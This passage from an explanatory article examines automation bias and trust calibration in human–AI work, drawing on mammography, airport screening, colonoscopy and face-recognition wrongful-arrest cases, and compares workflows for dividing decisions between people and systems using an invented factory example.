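A randomised part of the experiment gives better evidence that the source mattered. For half the cases, the researchers disclosed whether the first reader was software or a person. Second readers corrected first-reader errors in 19.1% of cases with disclosure and 13.6% without.

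Second readers also dismissed 13 correct cancer marks, all of them from the software, as would be expected if radiologists gave every software mark less weight, whether it was right or wrong. The final decision was less accurate when the software read first, at 80.8% compared with 85.0%, because the software made more false marks than the human readers and the second readers did not remove enough of them. Cancer was far more common in this sample than in ordinary screening, which may have made the radiologists more alert.

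### Marks in the wrong place

Airport systems that mark possible explosives create a particular risk of miscues, because officers also have to look for guns and knives. The system may mark a harmless block of cheese in a bag that has a knife at the other end. Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, tested 112 professional airport screeners to study this and analysed the results of 99.

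The screeners had up to 15 seconds to judge each of 534 X-ray images, which included 64 bombs, 32 guns and 32 knives. The simulated system marked 48 of the bombs, a hit rate of 75%. It also made 32 wrong marks, and the researchers varied where these appeared.

| Group | Wrong marks on harmless bags | Wrong marks on bags with a gun | Wrong marks on bags with a knife |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms only | 32 | 0 | 0 |
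| Miscues only | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| Both | 16 | 8 | 8 |

Screeners in the two groups with miscues found significantly fewer knives, a difference of about 8 percentage points across conditions. The results for guns, which are easier to see, were less consistent. Screeners in every group found between 90% and 93% of the bombs, so they must have found most of the ones that the system missed.

The 8-point difference covers all knife images, but only half of those in the miscues-only group had a wrong mark. If those marks caused the whole difference, detection on the affected images fell by about 16 points. Detection was lower even though every marked bag in the group contained a bomb, gun or knife, and a screener who noticed this could have rejected them all.

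Screeners who saw both false alarms and miscues did no better with knives than those who saw only miscues, although they had half as many miscues. Huegli and colleagues suggest that the miscues-only group learned to search elsewhere when a mark looked wrong, while the mixed group could not rely on that pattern.

Screeners may have stopped searching once they had dealt with the mark, although they took about the same time in all three groups. They may instead have spent their time examining the mark, or looked at the knife without recognising it. The cause is unclear because the researchers did not record eye movements.

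Huegli and colleagues argue that screeners cannot become complacent when only 48 of 80 alarms are correct. The results support this for bombs, because screeners rejected many wrong marks and found bombs that the system had not marked. But people who doubt a system can still miss a target elsewhere while they check its mark. Telling screeners to trust the system less would not necessarily make them search the rest of the bag.

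Huegli and colleagues cite earlier studies in which miscues did more harm than in their own. In one, by Goh and colleagues, students searching greyscale baggage images missed most of the knives after a miscue. Huegli and colleagues used colour X-ray images, which make targets easier to see and may have reduced the harm. They expect miscues to do more harm at airports, where targets are much rarer than the 24% in their test.

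Test results can hide miscues if they record only whether the system marked an item. Suppose the system marks 90 defective parts on the invented line, but 9 of those marks are in the wrong place. If the inspector checks only the marked spot and then releases the part, 19 defects escape instead of 10, but the system's reported hit rate is still 90%. Some airports send every marked bag to a second search so that they don't have to rely on the screener's verdict.

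### Ignoring correct alarms

People who have seen many false alarms may disregard a true one, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. In an earlier experiment by the same research group, reported in *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*, Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020) tested 122 airport screeners with simulated explosives detection systems of varying reliability. When the false-alarm rate was 20% and only 30% of alarms were correct, screeners ignored about half of the true alarms on difficult targets.

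Screeners complied less with alarms as the positive predictive value (the share of alarms that are correct) fell. In the later miscue experiment, 60% of alarms were correct and screeners still found at least 90% of the bombs. This fits the earlier finding, but the two experiments used different tasks, so the comparison is only suggestive. Hügli and colleagues recommend giving screeners clear instructions on how to respond when fewer than half of a system's alarms are correct.

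In these experiments, a screener who ignores an alarm may still have examined the marked area, mistaken a detonator for part of a radio and cleared the bag. The right response to an alarm depends on the stakes as well as on how likely the alarm is to be correct. If 70% of alarms are false, it is reasonable to think that an ambiguous object is probably harmless. But it is not reasonable to clear a bag that has a 30% chance of containing a bomb, because a search does far less harm than a missed bomb.

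Ignoring correct marks can cancel out the benefit of a good system. On the invented line, only 15% of marks are correct. If the inspector never opens a cleared part and dismisses a share d of the correct marks, the number of defects that escape is

10 + 90 × d

When d is 50%, 55 defects escape each shift. An inspector working without the system would find 70% of defects and let 30 escape. The inspector therefore does worse with the system than without it once d exceeds about 22%, even though the system finds 90% of the defects.

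Real bombs are so rare that nearly all alarms at an airport are false. Even if 1 bag in 1,000 contained a bomb, which is unrealistically high, a system with a 75% hit rate and a 7% false-alarm rate would be right in only about 1 alarm in 94. Screeners would learn from experience to distrust its alarms even more than participants did in the experiment where 30% of alarms were correct, unless test images or firm instructions gave them a reason to keep responding.

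The same effect may have led radiologists to dismiss the 13 correct cancer marks. Sossavi and colleagues list overload from false marks as one possible cause, along with faint tumours and badly sized boxes.

### Why the results differ

Preparation may partly explain why the trainees followed false marks on brain scans while the radiologists overturned false marks on mammograms. Kim and colleagues showed their participants only correct marks beforehand, whereas Sossavi and colleagues gave theirs a summary of the software's performance and common failures. The second readers in the mammogram study also had at least three years' experience, while the trainees had less than one year in brain imaging.

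The effect of a wrong output also depends on how easily a person can check it. A specialist can look at a marked artery and recognise a normal loop. A pathologist who sees an estimate of 40% tumour cells would have to count hundreds of cells to prove it wrong, and so has more reason to compromise between that figure and their own.

Frequent software mistakes give workers more opportunities to be misled, but also more reason to be suspicious. If the software is nearly always right, each mistake may be more persuasive, even though mistakes do less harm in total. An automation bias rate measured in one experiment therefore can't be used to predict what will happen with a different product.

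Large trials are a better guide to the overall effect of AI support at work. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a Swedish screening trial of nearly 106,000 women in which radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard double reading. Their reading workload fell by 44%. Sánchez treats the evidence of harm from wrong suggestions as weaker, because it comes from single studies or studies with limited designs.

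But workers can do better on average with the software and still do much worse on the images it gets wrong. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports an eye-tracking study in which readers' median hit rate fell from 71% to 39% when AI wrongly cleared a cancer. A hospital could benefit from the software overall while patients with an unusual type of tumour do worse.

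### A wrongful arrest in Florida

A police face-recognition system compares a photograph of an unknown person with a collection of known faces and returns the closest matches, which investigators are meant to test as leads. Robert Dillon's case shows how a later check can repeat the software's mistake. Much of the account consists of allegations from the lawsuit he filed in June 2026, not court findings.

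In November 2023, witnesses reported that a man had tried to lure a girl away from a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida. According to Reason's *ACLU Sues After Facial Recognition Falsely Identifies Florida Man* (2026), the responding officer used a phone to photograph the security footage on a screen. The suspect's face was blurred, partly in shadow and turned to one side. Weeks later, a facial recognition search of these photographs returned Dillon as a match, though he lived more than 300 miles away and said he had never been to the town.

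The police report described the software as 93% confident that Dillon was the suspect. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* calls the figure a similarity score. Such a score is the software's measure of how alike two images are. It isn't the probability that they show the same person, which also depends on how many other people would score as high. Common Dreams' *Florida Man's Wrongful Arrest Suit Highlights Dangers of AI Facial Recognition* reports that the system held tens of millions of photographs at its peak in 2021.

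Police then had several ways to test the match:

| Possible check | What happened | Independent of the match? |
|---|---|---|
| Photo line-up | Police included Dillon because of the match | No |
| Number-plate readers | Found no trace of his vehicles in the town within 48 hours of the incident | Yes |
| Records of the suspect's mobile food order | Police allegedly never requested them | Yes |
| Footage of earlier visits by the suspect, whom the manager called a regular customer | Police did not search it | Yes |
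| Location of Dillon's phone | Police did not obtain it | Yes |
| Evidence that Dillon was at work | His lawyer supplied it after the arrest | Yes |

The line-up was a poor test because the software had already selected Dillon for looking like the suspect, and an innocent person who resembles the culprit is more likely to be picked out. According to the ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026), the witness who viewed the line-up had not seen the crime.

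A hypothetical example shows how little such a check can add. Suppose ten people in a collection match a photograph equally well and one of them is the culprit, so each has a 10% chance of being guilty. Suppose also that witnesses pick the culprit from a line-up 60% of the time and an innocent lookalike 50% of the time. If a witness picks one of the ten, the chance that this person is guilty rises only to 12%. If witnesses picked an innocent lookalike only one time in six, the rate expected by chance in a line-up of six, it would rise to 29%.

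The number-plate search could have exposed the error because its result did not depend on Dillon's face. The result was a reason to look further, although it did not prove his innocence, since he could have travelled in another car. The complaint alleges that the lead investigator, Scott O'Connell, knowingly left evidence in Dillon's favour out of the warrant application. If that is true, over-reliance on software would not fully explain the arrest. Deputies arrested Dillon in August 2024, and prosecutors dropped the charges more than two months later.

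As of June 2026, the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) counted 15 people in the United States publicly known to have been wrongfully arrested after police relied on incorrect face-recognition results. The count cannot show how often such errors happen without the total number of searches and arrests.

Another lawsuit describes a similar failure to check a match. Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* reports that Angela Lipps spent about six months in jail over bank thefts in North Dakota, a state she says she had never visited. Her complaint alleges that a detective sought the arrest warrant without corroborating the match, although state policy prohibited officers from relying on face recognition alone.

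In November 2026, a federal judge in Kentucky let another man, Alain Vizcay Osorio, proceed with a suit against a detective over his 2024 arrest. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that the judge ruled the Constitution forbids arrests based only on an uncorroborated AI conclusion. Osorio had shown that he was not at the bank when someone presented the fraudulent cheque.

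## How workers come to expect too much of a system

An investigator who treats a face match as proof, or an inspector who never opens a part the system has cleared, may believe that the software is more reliable than it is. Workers form such beliefs partly before they use a system, from what suppliers, managers and colleagues tell them. They then adjust these beliefs as they watch the system succeed and fail. But in most workplaces they don't see every failure, so experience can mislead them too.

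### First impressions

People commonly assume that a machine is perfect until they see how it performs, according to *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems* (Lucas, Becerik-Gerber and Roll, 2024). They also tend to assume that its designers meant well, so they trust a new machine sooner than a new colleague. The article reviews theory and earlier experiments, mainly about machines that do a coworker's job, so its conclusions may apply less to a camera that workers regard as a measuring tool.

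Companies use marketing and design to make a system seem like an expert, which raises trust in its competence. A supplier can also create false expectations with an accurate figure. The supplier of the invented system could truthfully advertise a hit rate of 95% if it had tested the system only on matte parts. But the factory would get a hit rate of 90%, which would fall to 75% once the new customer's glossy parts arrived.

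Polished output can also lead workers to expect too much of a system. Lucas and colleagues cite research in which explanations made people more likely to trust a system whether or not it was correct. A neat red box or a stated confidence of 99% might also increase trust, even if the network's confidence exceeds its accuracy.

A polished first impression can also reduce trust if the system later makes errors. In an experiment that Lucas and colleagues describe, some people had a smooth, friendly conversation with a robot before doing a task with it. The robot then made superficial errors, such as repeating its answers, although all its recommendations were correct. People who had chatted with it first trusted it less than those who had not, apparently because the conversation had raised their expectations. Workers might similarly trust a vision system too little because its screen freezes,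 or too much because its display is tidy.

Managers may accept a system for reasons that have little to do with how it works. In *Trust Without Understanding*, Joyce and Nabrzyski (2026) studied a vision system used in meat, poultry and fish production, through nine interviews with the supplier's staff and the processor's project lead. The system gained acceptance as measuring equipment rather than as AI. Its hardware survived harsh conditions, it fitted existing routines, and it passed the kinds of quality check the company already used. The people involved also treated its errors as low-stakes.

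One of those checks was gauge R&R, which measures how much the readings vary when the same person or different people measure an item repeatedly. This is a sensible test of consistency, but it doesn't measure accuracy, so a camera that cleared the same cracked part every time would pass.

Joyce and Nabrzyski also found that people changed what counted as a right answer, and how they defined accuracy, to keep the system usable. A wider allowance for error may be reasonable if small errors do no harm. But it raises the reported accuracy without changing the readings, and a worker who sees only the percentage can't tell that the allowance has changed. *Trust Without Understanding*, a summary of the research by the consulting firm OwnYourAI, adds that new supervisors came to accept the system as "the gospel". The interviews did not include line workers, so they are evidence of how an organisation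 comes to trust a system, but only indirect evidence of what its operators believe.

### Misses that nobody sees

An inspector who properly examines every mark on the invented line discovers all 495 false alarms, but learns of the 10 misses only if someone catches them. If the inspector catches 30% of the misses, or 3, the other 7 leave the factory unnoticed. The inspector then knows of 93 defects, 90 of which the system marked, so the system seems to find 97% of defects when it finds 90%.

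More generally, let h be the true hit rate and c, as before, the share of the system's misses that someone catches. The worker knows about a share h of all defects from the system's marks, and a further (1 − h) × c from misses that come to light. The apparent hit rate is the share that the system marked, divided by the share that the worker knows about:

apparent hit rate = h ÷ [h + (1 − h) × c]

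| Invented example: apparent hit rate | True hit rate 98% | True hit rate 90% | True hit rate 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker catches every miss | 98% | 90% | 75% |
| Worker catches 70% of misses | 98.6% | 92.8% | 81.1% |
| Worker catches 30% of misses | 99.4% | 96.8% | 90.9% |
| Worker catches 10% of misses | 99.8% | 98.9% | 96.8% |
| Worker catches none | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A system's apparent reliability is accurate only if the worker catches every miss, and a worker who has stopped checking will see no misses at all. Trust built on a run of early successes can therefore reinforce itself. The worker checks less because the system seems reliable, catches fewer of its misses, and so finds it even more reliable.

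Less checking can also hide a decline in the system's performance. Suppose more glossy parts arrive and the system's hit rate falls from 90% to 75%. Meanwhile, the inspector gets busier and goes from catching 30% of the misses to catching 10%. The apparent hit rate stays at 96.8%, but the defects leaving the factory rise from 7 to 22.5 in every 100.

Customer complaints reveal some misses later, but they may not change the inspector's estimate of the system much. If the factory learns of a fifth of the escaped defects and tells the inspector, known misses rise from 3 to 4.4 a shift, and the system still seems to find 95% of defects.

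An inspector who reopens every twentieth cleared part sees about one miss every two shifts, so the hit rate looks like 99.4%. The inspector can correct this error by multiplying the misses by 20, which is the principle behind audit sampling. The result is a fair estimate of the total if the reopened parts are chosen at random and the inspector overlooks nothing in them.

The formula models the evidence available to a worker and is not based on measurements of what workers believe. People do not keep a tally of every defect, and one serious miss may affect their opinion more than a hundred correct marks. The formula also assumes that the inspector confirms every correct mark. If the inspector wrongly dismisses one in five, another 18 real defects look like false alarms. The system then seems to be right in 12% of its marks instead of 15%, but still seems to find 96% of defects. The same inspector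 would therefore underestimate how reliable the system's marks are and overestimate how reliable its clearances are.

Managers would not discover this by asking inspectors whether they trust the system the right amount, because an inspector whose experience suggests a 97% hit rate could honestly say yes. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* explains that a direct test of calibration has to compare people's trust with independent evidence of the system's performance. That study had no such evidence, so it recorded only users' own opinions of how well calibrated their trust was.

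### Distrust after visible errors

In experiments, people often underestimate how reliable an imperfect aid is. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this too may come from expecting perfection, which leads people to give errors too much weight. They describe an experiment in which Barg-Walkow and Rogers told participants in a simulated warehouse job that an aid was 60%, 75% or 90% reliable, although it was 75% reliable for everyone. People who had heard 60% or 75% underestimated its reliability, while those who had heard 90% estimated it more accurately.

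In that experiment, people tended to underrate the aid, so an exaggerated claim about it made their beliefs more accurate. The same claim would do harm on a factory line where hidden misses already make the system look better than it is.

People can revise their first impression of a system's reliability. In a simulated X-ray task by Pop and colleagues, an aid's reliability fell from 100% to 80%, rose from 60% to 80% or stayed at 80%. Participants' estimates followed these changes, and those who expected the most from automation responded most strongly. But knowing how often an aid fails does not show which of its answers are wrong, and Merritt and colleagues found no evidence in another experiment that such adjustments helped people identify the aid's failures.

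Lucas and colleagues report that people respond to moderate or large differences in reliability but are fairly insensitive to small ones. Reliability that varies from one item to the next is also hard to learn. Zhang and colleagues had students sort shapes into circles and ellipses with advice from automated aids of differing reliability. An aid's reliability affected performance less when the aids appeared in random order than when each had its own session. A vision system that handles matte parts well and glossy parts badly presents a similar problem if both kinds arrive on the same conveyor.

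Researchers can miss such differences if they ask only about trust in a system as a whole. For this reason, *Humans, AI, and Context* (2023), an interview study with users of a computer vision app, also asked about particular situations in which people might use it.

After a visible error, people can go from trusting a system too much to trusting it too little, and Lucas and colleagues warn that their trust may never recover. According to research that Zhang and colleagues cite, failures on easy tasks damage trust the most because people notice them more. An inspector could therefore stop trusting a system that misses one large dent but keep trusting one that misses dozens of hairline cracks.

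This evidence is compatible with the apparent-hit-rate formula. Zhang and colleagues gave participants feedback after every trial, which is like setting c to 100%. People who see all of an aid's errors may judge it too harshly. A factory inspector, however, sees nearly all the false alarms but few of the misses, and so has reason to distrust the system when it marks an item and to trust it too much when it clears one.

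### What expertise changes

Experts may follow a system more closely than novices do, even when they don't report trusting it more. In *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, certified airport screeners and students searched for guns and knives, and some participants used an automated aid. The aid flagged every image that contained a gun or knife, but it also raised false alarms and sometimes marked the wrong object.

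| | Screeners | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust in the aid, from 1 to 7 | 4.3 | 4.0 |
| Agreed when the aid reported a target | 76% | 58% |
| Agreed when the aid reported no target | 96% | 88% |

The difference in trust could easily be due to chance, but both differences in behaviour were statistically significant. The aid was correct about 75% of the time when it reported a target and every time it reported no target. The screeners' behaviour therefore matched the aid's reliability better, and the researchers suggest that experience helped the screeners judge how reliable it was.

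A simpler explanation is that the screeners were better at finding guns and knives. Someone who can recognise a gun will usually agree with an aid that has correctly marked one, even with no opinion of the aid. The two percentages measure only how often the final answers matched the aid's, so they can't show which explanation is right. Because all of the aid's clearances were correct, the experiment also did not test whether experts would overlook its misses.

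Among the 12 screeners who used the aid, those who reported more trust in it on the questionnaire were no more likely to agree with it. Three others had switched it off for most or all of the test. Professional screeners with the aid detected targets no better than those without it, while students improved with it.

### Confidence in one's own ability

Workers can also overestimate how many of the system's errors they would catch. Zhang and colleagues cite research in which people overestimated their own competence, especially when a task looked easy. Checking parts the system has cleared looks easy because nearly all of them are good.

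The inspector on the hypothetical production line sees little evidence to the contrary. If the inspector catches 3 of the system's 10 misses, those 3 may be the only ones anyone in the factory knows about. Inspection then appears to catch everything the system misses.

Overconfidence in the system and overconfidence in one's own checking multiply each other's effects. Suppose an inspector believes that the system misses 3% of defects, as the apparent hit rate suggests, and expects to catch 70% of those misses. The inspector would then expect about 1 defect in 100 to escape. If the system actually misses 10% and the inspector catches only 30% of those, 7 in 100 escape. A manager with the same beliefs as the inspector would see no need for another check.

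Self-confidence can also lead people to reject good advice. Zhang and colleagues describe other research in which drivers and other decision makers were more likely to disregard automated advice when they trusted themselves more than the machine, particularly in familiar settings. One study also found that people have a basic bias towards trusting their own abilities over the system's.

Confidence is sometimes justified. The airport screeners rated their confidence at 7.5 out of 10, compared with 4.4 for the students, and they performed much better. But people who are good at finding guns in a test where half the bags contain a weapon will not necessarily notice a rare failure by the software. The research on self-confidence is mostly about whether people take advice, so it does not show how much workers overestimate their ability to step in.

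### Loss of skill

Even an accurate view of one's own ability becomes wrong if the skill fades through disuse. Suppose an attentive inspector on the invented line used to find 70% of defects and now finds 56%. The number of defects that escape rises from 3 to 4.4 in every 100 when the system is running, and from 30 to 44 when it is out of order and the inspector works alone.

The main clinical evidence for such a loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark possible adenomas on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced this software in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The study compared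 examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before the software was introduced with those done without it in the three months after.

| Examinations without AI | Before the centres introduced AI | After |
|---|---|---|
| Number of examinations | 795 | 648 |
| Found at least one adenoma | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| Adenomas per examination | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Advanced adenomas per examination | 0.062 | 0.063 |
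| Found cancer | 0.8% | 1.2% |

The share of examinations that found an adenoma fell by 6 percentage points, or about a fifth, though the true fall could plausibly be from 1.6 to 10.5 points. None of the other changes was statistically significant. Advanced adenomas and cancers were rare in both periods, so the study can't rule out a moderate change in how well doctors found them.

This was an observational study. After AI was introduced, a schedule determined which days used it, but no days used it beforehand, so the comparison between the two periods was not randomised. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the number of adenomas, but more of them were men, which would raise it. After Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower in the second period.

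Other differences may remain. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel as they withdrew the camera, which can strongly affect how many adenomas they find. Sánchez lists seasonal variation and a general trend over time as other possible causes.

The doctors may simply have been busier after the software arrived. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, notes that the total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Osmani also doubts that doctors who averaged more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that they may have changed their habits instead.

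A change of habit might be easier to reverse than a loss of skill, but patients examined without AI would be worse off either way. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors who get reliable help with spotting growths may practise that skill less and focus more on other parts of the job, such as exposing hidden areas of the bowel. The study did not measure whether this happened. In a reply published with the letter, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori describe their work as a source of hypotheses and call for rigorous trials.

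A separate Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The table shows the share of examinations in which doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. Polyps are growths that include adenomas.

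| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| More than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the rise among less experienced doctors while they used AI was statistically significant. Neither group did significantly better or worse after losing the software than before getting it. However, three of the seven less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. They also had many months of ordinary practice between the first phase and the last, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

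The result for the experienced doctors is more informative because they did over 1,000 examinations in each phase, but it doesn't refute the Polish finding. Pedersen and colleagues tested doctors after they had stopped using AI, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days, so the decline may be temporary. The Norwegian measure also left out polyps smaller than 5 mm, and the Polish decline may have been mostly in small growths. The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it. If they paid little attention to its marks, they had little chance to come to depend on them.

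A three-year Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues also found that doctors' detection of adenomas without AI did not decline. But *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about that study, points out that doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often, and more large adenomas, in the group examined without AI. The letter suggests that the software may distract doctors with trivial growths. The study was observational, so differences between the patients could also explain the gap, even though the groups were well matched. If distraction is the cause, counting all adenomas together would overstate doctors' performance, because the extra small growths would offset the dangerous ones they missed.

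## Which decisions to give the system and which to give people

The workflow determines how much complacency and fading skill matter. If inspectors see only the parts the system marks, they cannot catch a defect it misses, however attentive they are. Having inspectors judge every part before seeing the system's result gives the factory a second chance to catch each defect, but it requires far more human work.

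The table compares five arrangements on the invented line, assuming that the inspector finds 70% of defects, including 70% of those the system misses, and wrongly rejects 2% of good parts when working independently. The last column shows the best case because it is calculated as if people resolved every mark and disagreement correctly.

| Invented example, one shift | Parts people look at | Defects that escape |
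|---|---|---|
| Inspector judges every part, then sees the system's marks | 10,000, then 512 again | 3 |
| Inspector sees each part and the system's verdict together | 10,000 | 3 to 10 |
| System sorts, and the inspector sees only marked parts | 585 | 10 |
| Inspector and system judge separately, and a third party settles disagreements | 10,000, then 707 again | 3 |
| Factory rejects every marked part automatically | 0 | 10 |

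The inspector passed 512 parts that the system marked, and these get a second look; 27 of them are defective. The other 195 of the 707 disagreements are parts that only the inspector rejected. At ten seconds a part, looking at all 10,000 parts takes 28 hours, while looking at the 585 marked parts takes under two.

### The person first, or both at once

An inspector who judges first can find defects that the system misses, and the system can then point out defects that the inspector missed. Inspectors can become complacent at both steps. People who expect marks may search less thoroughly before the marks appear, as in the eye-tracking study that Kunar cites. Because 485 of the 512 second looks are at good parts, the inspector may then get used to keeping the first verdict. If the inspector dismissed half of the 27 correct marks, the number of escaped defects would rise from 3 to 16 or 17.

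Inspectors who see the system's result from the start don't need to look a second time. They can still correct its misses and false alarms, but their opinion is no longer independent. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* measured the effect on 758 mammography examinations, half of which showed cancer.

| Reader | Cancers flagged, out of 379 | Healthy examinations flagged, out of 379 |
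|---|---|---|
| Radiologists without AI | 318 | 126 |
| Radiologists with AI | 295 | 57 |
| AI alone | 261 | 15 |

With the software's help, the radiologists' judgments moved closer to the software's. They raised less than half as many false alarms but flagged 23 fewer cancers. The unusually high share of cancers among the images probably made them more suspicious than they would be at work. The radiologists who had originally read these images in ordinary screening flagged only 241 of the cancers, with 17 false alarms.

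A workplace can also have the system assess each case first and a person review the result. For the software they tested, Sossavi and colleagues estimate that 20.8% of women would be recalled this way at ordinary cancer rates, compared with 16.8% when a radiologist reads first.

### The system sorts the cases

The cheapest arrangement that keeps a person involved sends only some cases to people. *Breast cancer screening with digital breast tomosynthesis* calls one version an "AI gatekeeper", in which the software removes examinations it considers normal and two radiologists read the rest. The radiologists can correct false alarms, but they never see the examinations in which the software missed a cancer. Their complacency affects only the examinations they read. The managers who decided that nobody needs to read the removed examinations can also become complacent, and they have even less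 chance of noticing a miss.

A milder version has at least one person review every case and uses the system to decide which cases get a second reviewer. MASAI, the Swedish trial of nearly 106,000 women, worked this way, and its AI support raised cancer detection and cut reading work by 44%. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that the software sent low-risk and intermediate-risk examinations to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and also gave the radiologists decision support.

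The final results cover interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening and the next one, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. They are the best available count of what screening missed, although some may have been too small to see at the time. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 with standard double reading, or about 82 cancers compared with 93.

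The difference could easily be due to chance. The true rate with AI could plausibly be anywhere from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers wanted to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and they narrowly did. The trial is therefore good evidence that AI support did not cause many more missed cancers, but it does not show that AI support prevented any.

Sensitivity, the share of all known cancers that screening found, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and 98.5% of healthy women in both groups were correctly cleared. Most of the difference in sensitivity comes from the extra cancers that radiologists with AI found at screening, 1.4 per 1,000 women. Interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Many of the extra cancers would therefore not have been diagnosed before the next screening, and some might never have caused harm.

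*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, is more favourable. Most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, which the panel considers a sign of real benefit. Gommers and colleagues also found higher sensitivity for invasive cancer but not for in-situ cancer, which is more likely to stay harmless.

MASAI tested a reduction from two radiologists to one, with software support, so it provides little evidence about removing people altogether. It also can't show whether radiologists searched low-risk images less carefully, because the software's help could have made up for any lapse. A larger British trial will similarly test whether most images need only one specialist instead of two. Nearly 700,000 women will take part over three years, according to NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted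 NHS breast screening trial*.

### Two judgements and a third to settle them

When the person and the system judge separately, neither can influence the other. Each can catch the other's misses, but someone has to settle the disagreements. ScreenTrustCAD, a study at a Stockholm hospital, tested this arrangement on 55,581 women. Two radiologists and a commercial AI product each assessed every examination independently. If any of the three flagged an examination, two radiologists discussed the images, using the AI's scores and markings, and decided whether to recall the woman for more tests.

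In *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*, Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2023) could work out the result for each combination of first readers because each examination had all three readings.

| First readers | Sent for discussion | Recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 250 |
| One radiologist and AI | 4,972 | 1,556 | 261 |
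| AI alone | 3,162 | 861 | 246 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 6,002 | 1,716 | 269 |

Replacing one radiologist with the software led to 11 more cancers found and slightly fewer recalls. For every 100,000 women, it would eliminate 100,000 readings and add 1,562 discussions. In a retrospective Norwegian analysis, *Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms*, replacing one reader with AI also raised the share of examinations needing discussion, from 8.8% to 10.4%, but slightly reduced the cancers found at screening, from 6.1 to 5.9 per 1,000.

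Errors in the third judgement can cancel the benefit of the first two. On the invented line, 34 of the 707 disputed parts are defective. If the third party wrongly passes one in five of those, about 7 more defects escape. That brings the total to 10 escaped defects, the same as if the factory had rejected every marked part, even though people have looked at parts more than 10,000 times.

ScreenTrustCAD's discussion panels were wary of recalling women whom only the software had flagged. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports that the panels recalled 4.6% of these women, compared with 14.2% of those flagged by one radiologist alone. Yet 22% of the women recalled after only the software flagged them had cancer, compared with 3.4% of those recalled after only one radiologist did.

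The panels seem to have distrusted accurate software, and they may have dismissed cancers it had found. But the signs in those images may have been harder for radiologists to see, as the researchers suggest. The panels also knew that two colleagues had already found nothing suspicious. The few women they recalled after AI-only flags may have been the most obvious cases, so recalling more women might not have found cancer at the same rate. Follow-up of interval cancers should help settle the question.

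Dembrower and colleagues did not know how many cancers all three readers missed, so they could compare the arrangements but not calculate the share of all cancers each one found. The radiologists had a median of 17 years' experience, and Lunit, which makes the software, helped fund the work. The researchers had set the software's threshold using 6,625 past examinations from the same make of machine at two local hospitals. A clinic that installed the software without this step might get different results.

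Some workplaces replace the third judgement with a fixed rule. If the invented factory rejects a part whenever either the inspector or the system objects, 3 defects escape and it loses 683 good parts. If it rejects a part only when both object, 37 defects escape and it loses about 10 good parts. *Application of human-in-the-loop hybrid augmented intelligence approach in security inspection system* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar choice between two strategies for combining human and machine decisions, and recommends "Reject-priority" for sites with strict safety requirements and "Clear-priority" for sites with heavy traffic.

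Complacency can still enter through social loafing, because each reader knows that another will look.

### Automatic action on every mark

A workplace can also stop workers from overruling an alarm. At some airports, a bag that triggers the explosives detector goes straight to a second search, where staff open it or test it for traces of explosives. At others, the screener first studies the X-ray image and may cancel the alarm. According to Huegli and colleagues, current detectors find 75–90% of explosives and raise false alarms on 6–20% of harmless bags. Some countries still let screeners cancel alarms because automatic action would send all those harmless bags to a second search.

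Automatically sending every bag that sets off an alarm for further checks prevents screeners from dismissing a correct alarm. It can also limit the harm when the detector marks the wrong place, which is why Huegli and colleagues suggest considering it. Staff who open the whole bag may find a knife that the detector did not mark, although a test for traces of explosives would not reveal the knife. Bags that set off no alarm still depend entirely on the screener, so complacency about those bags remains a problem.

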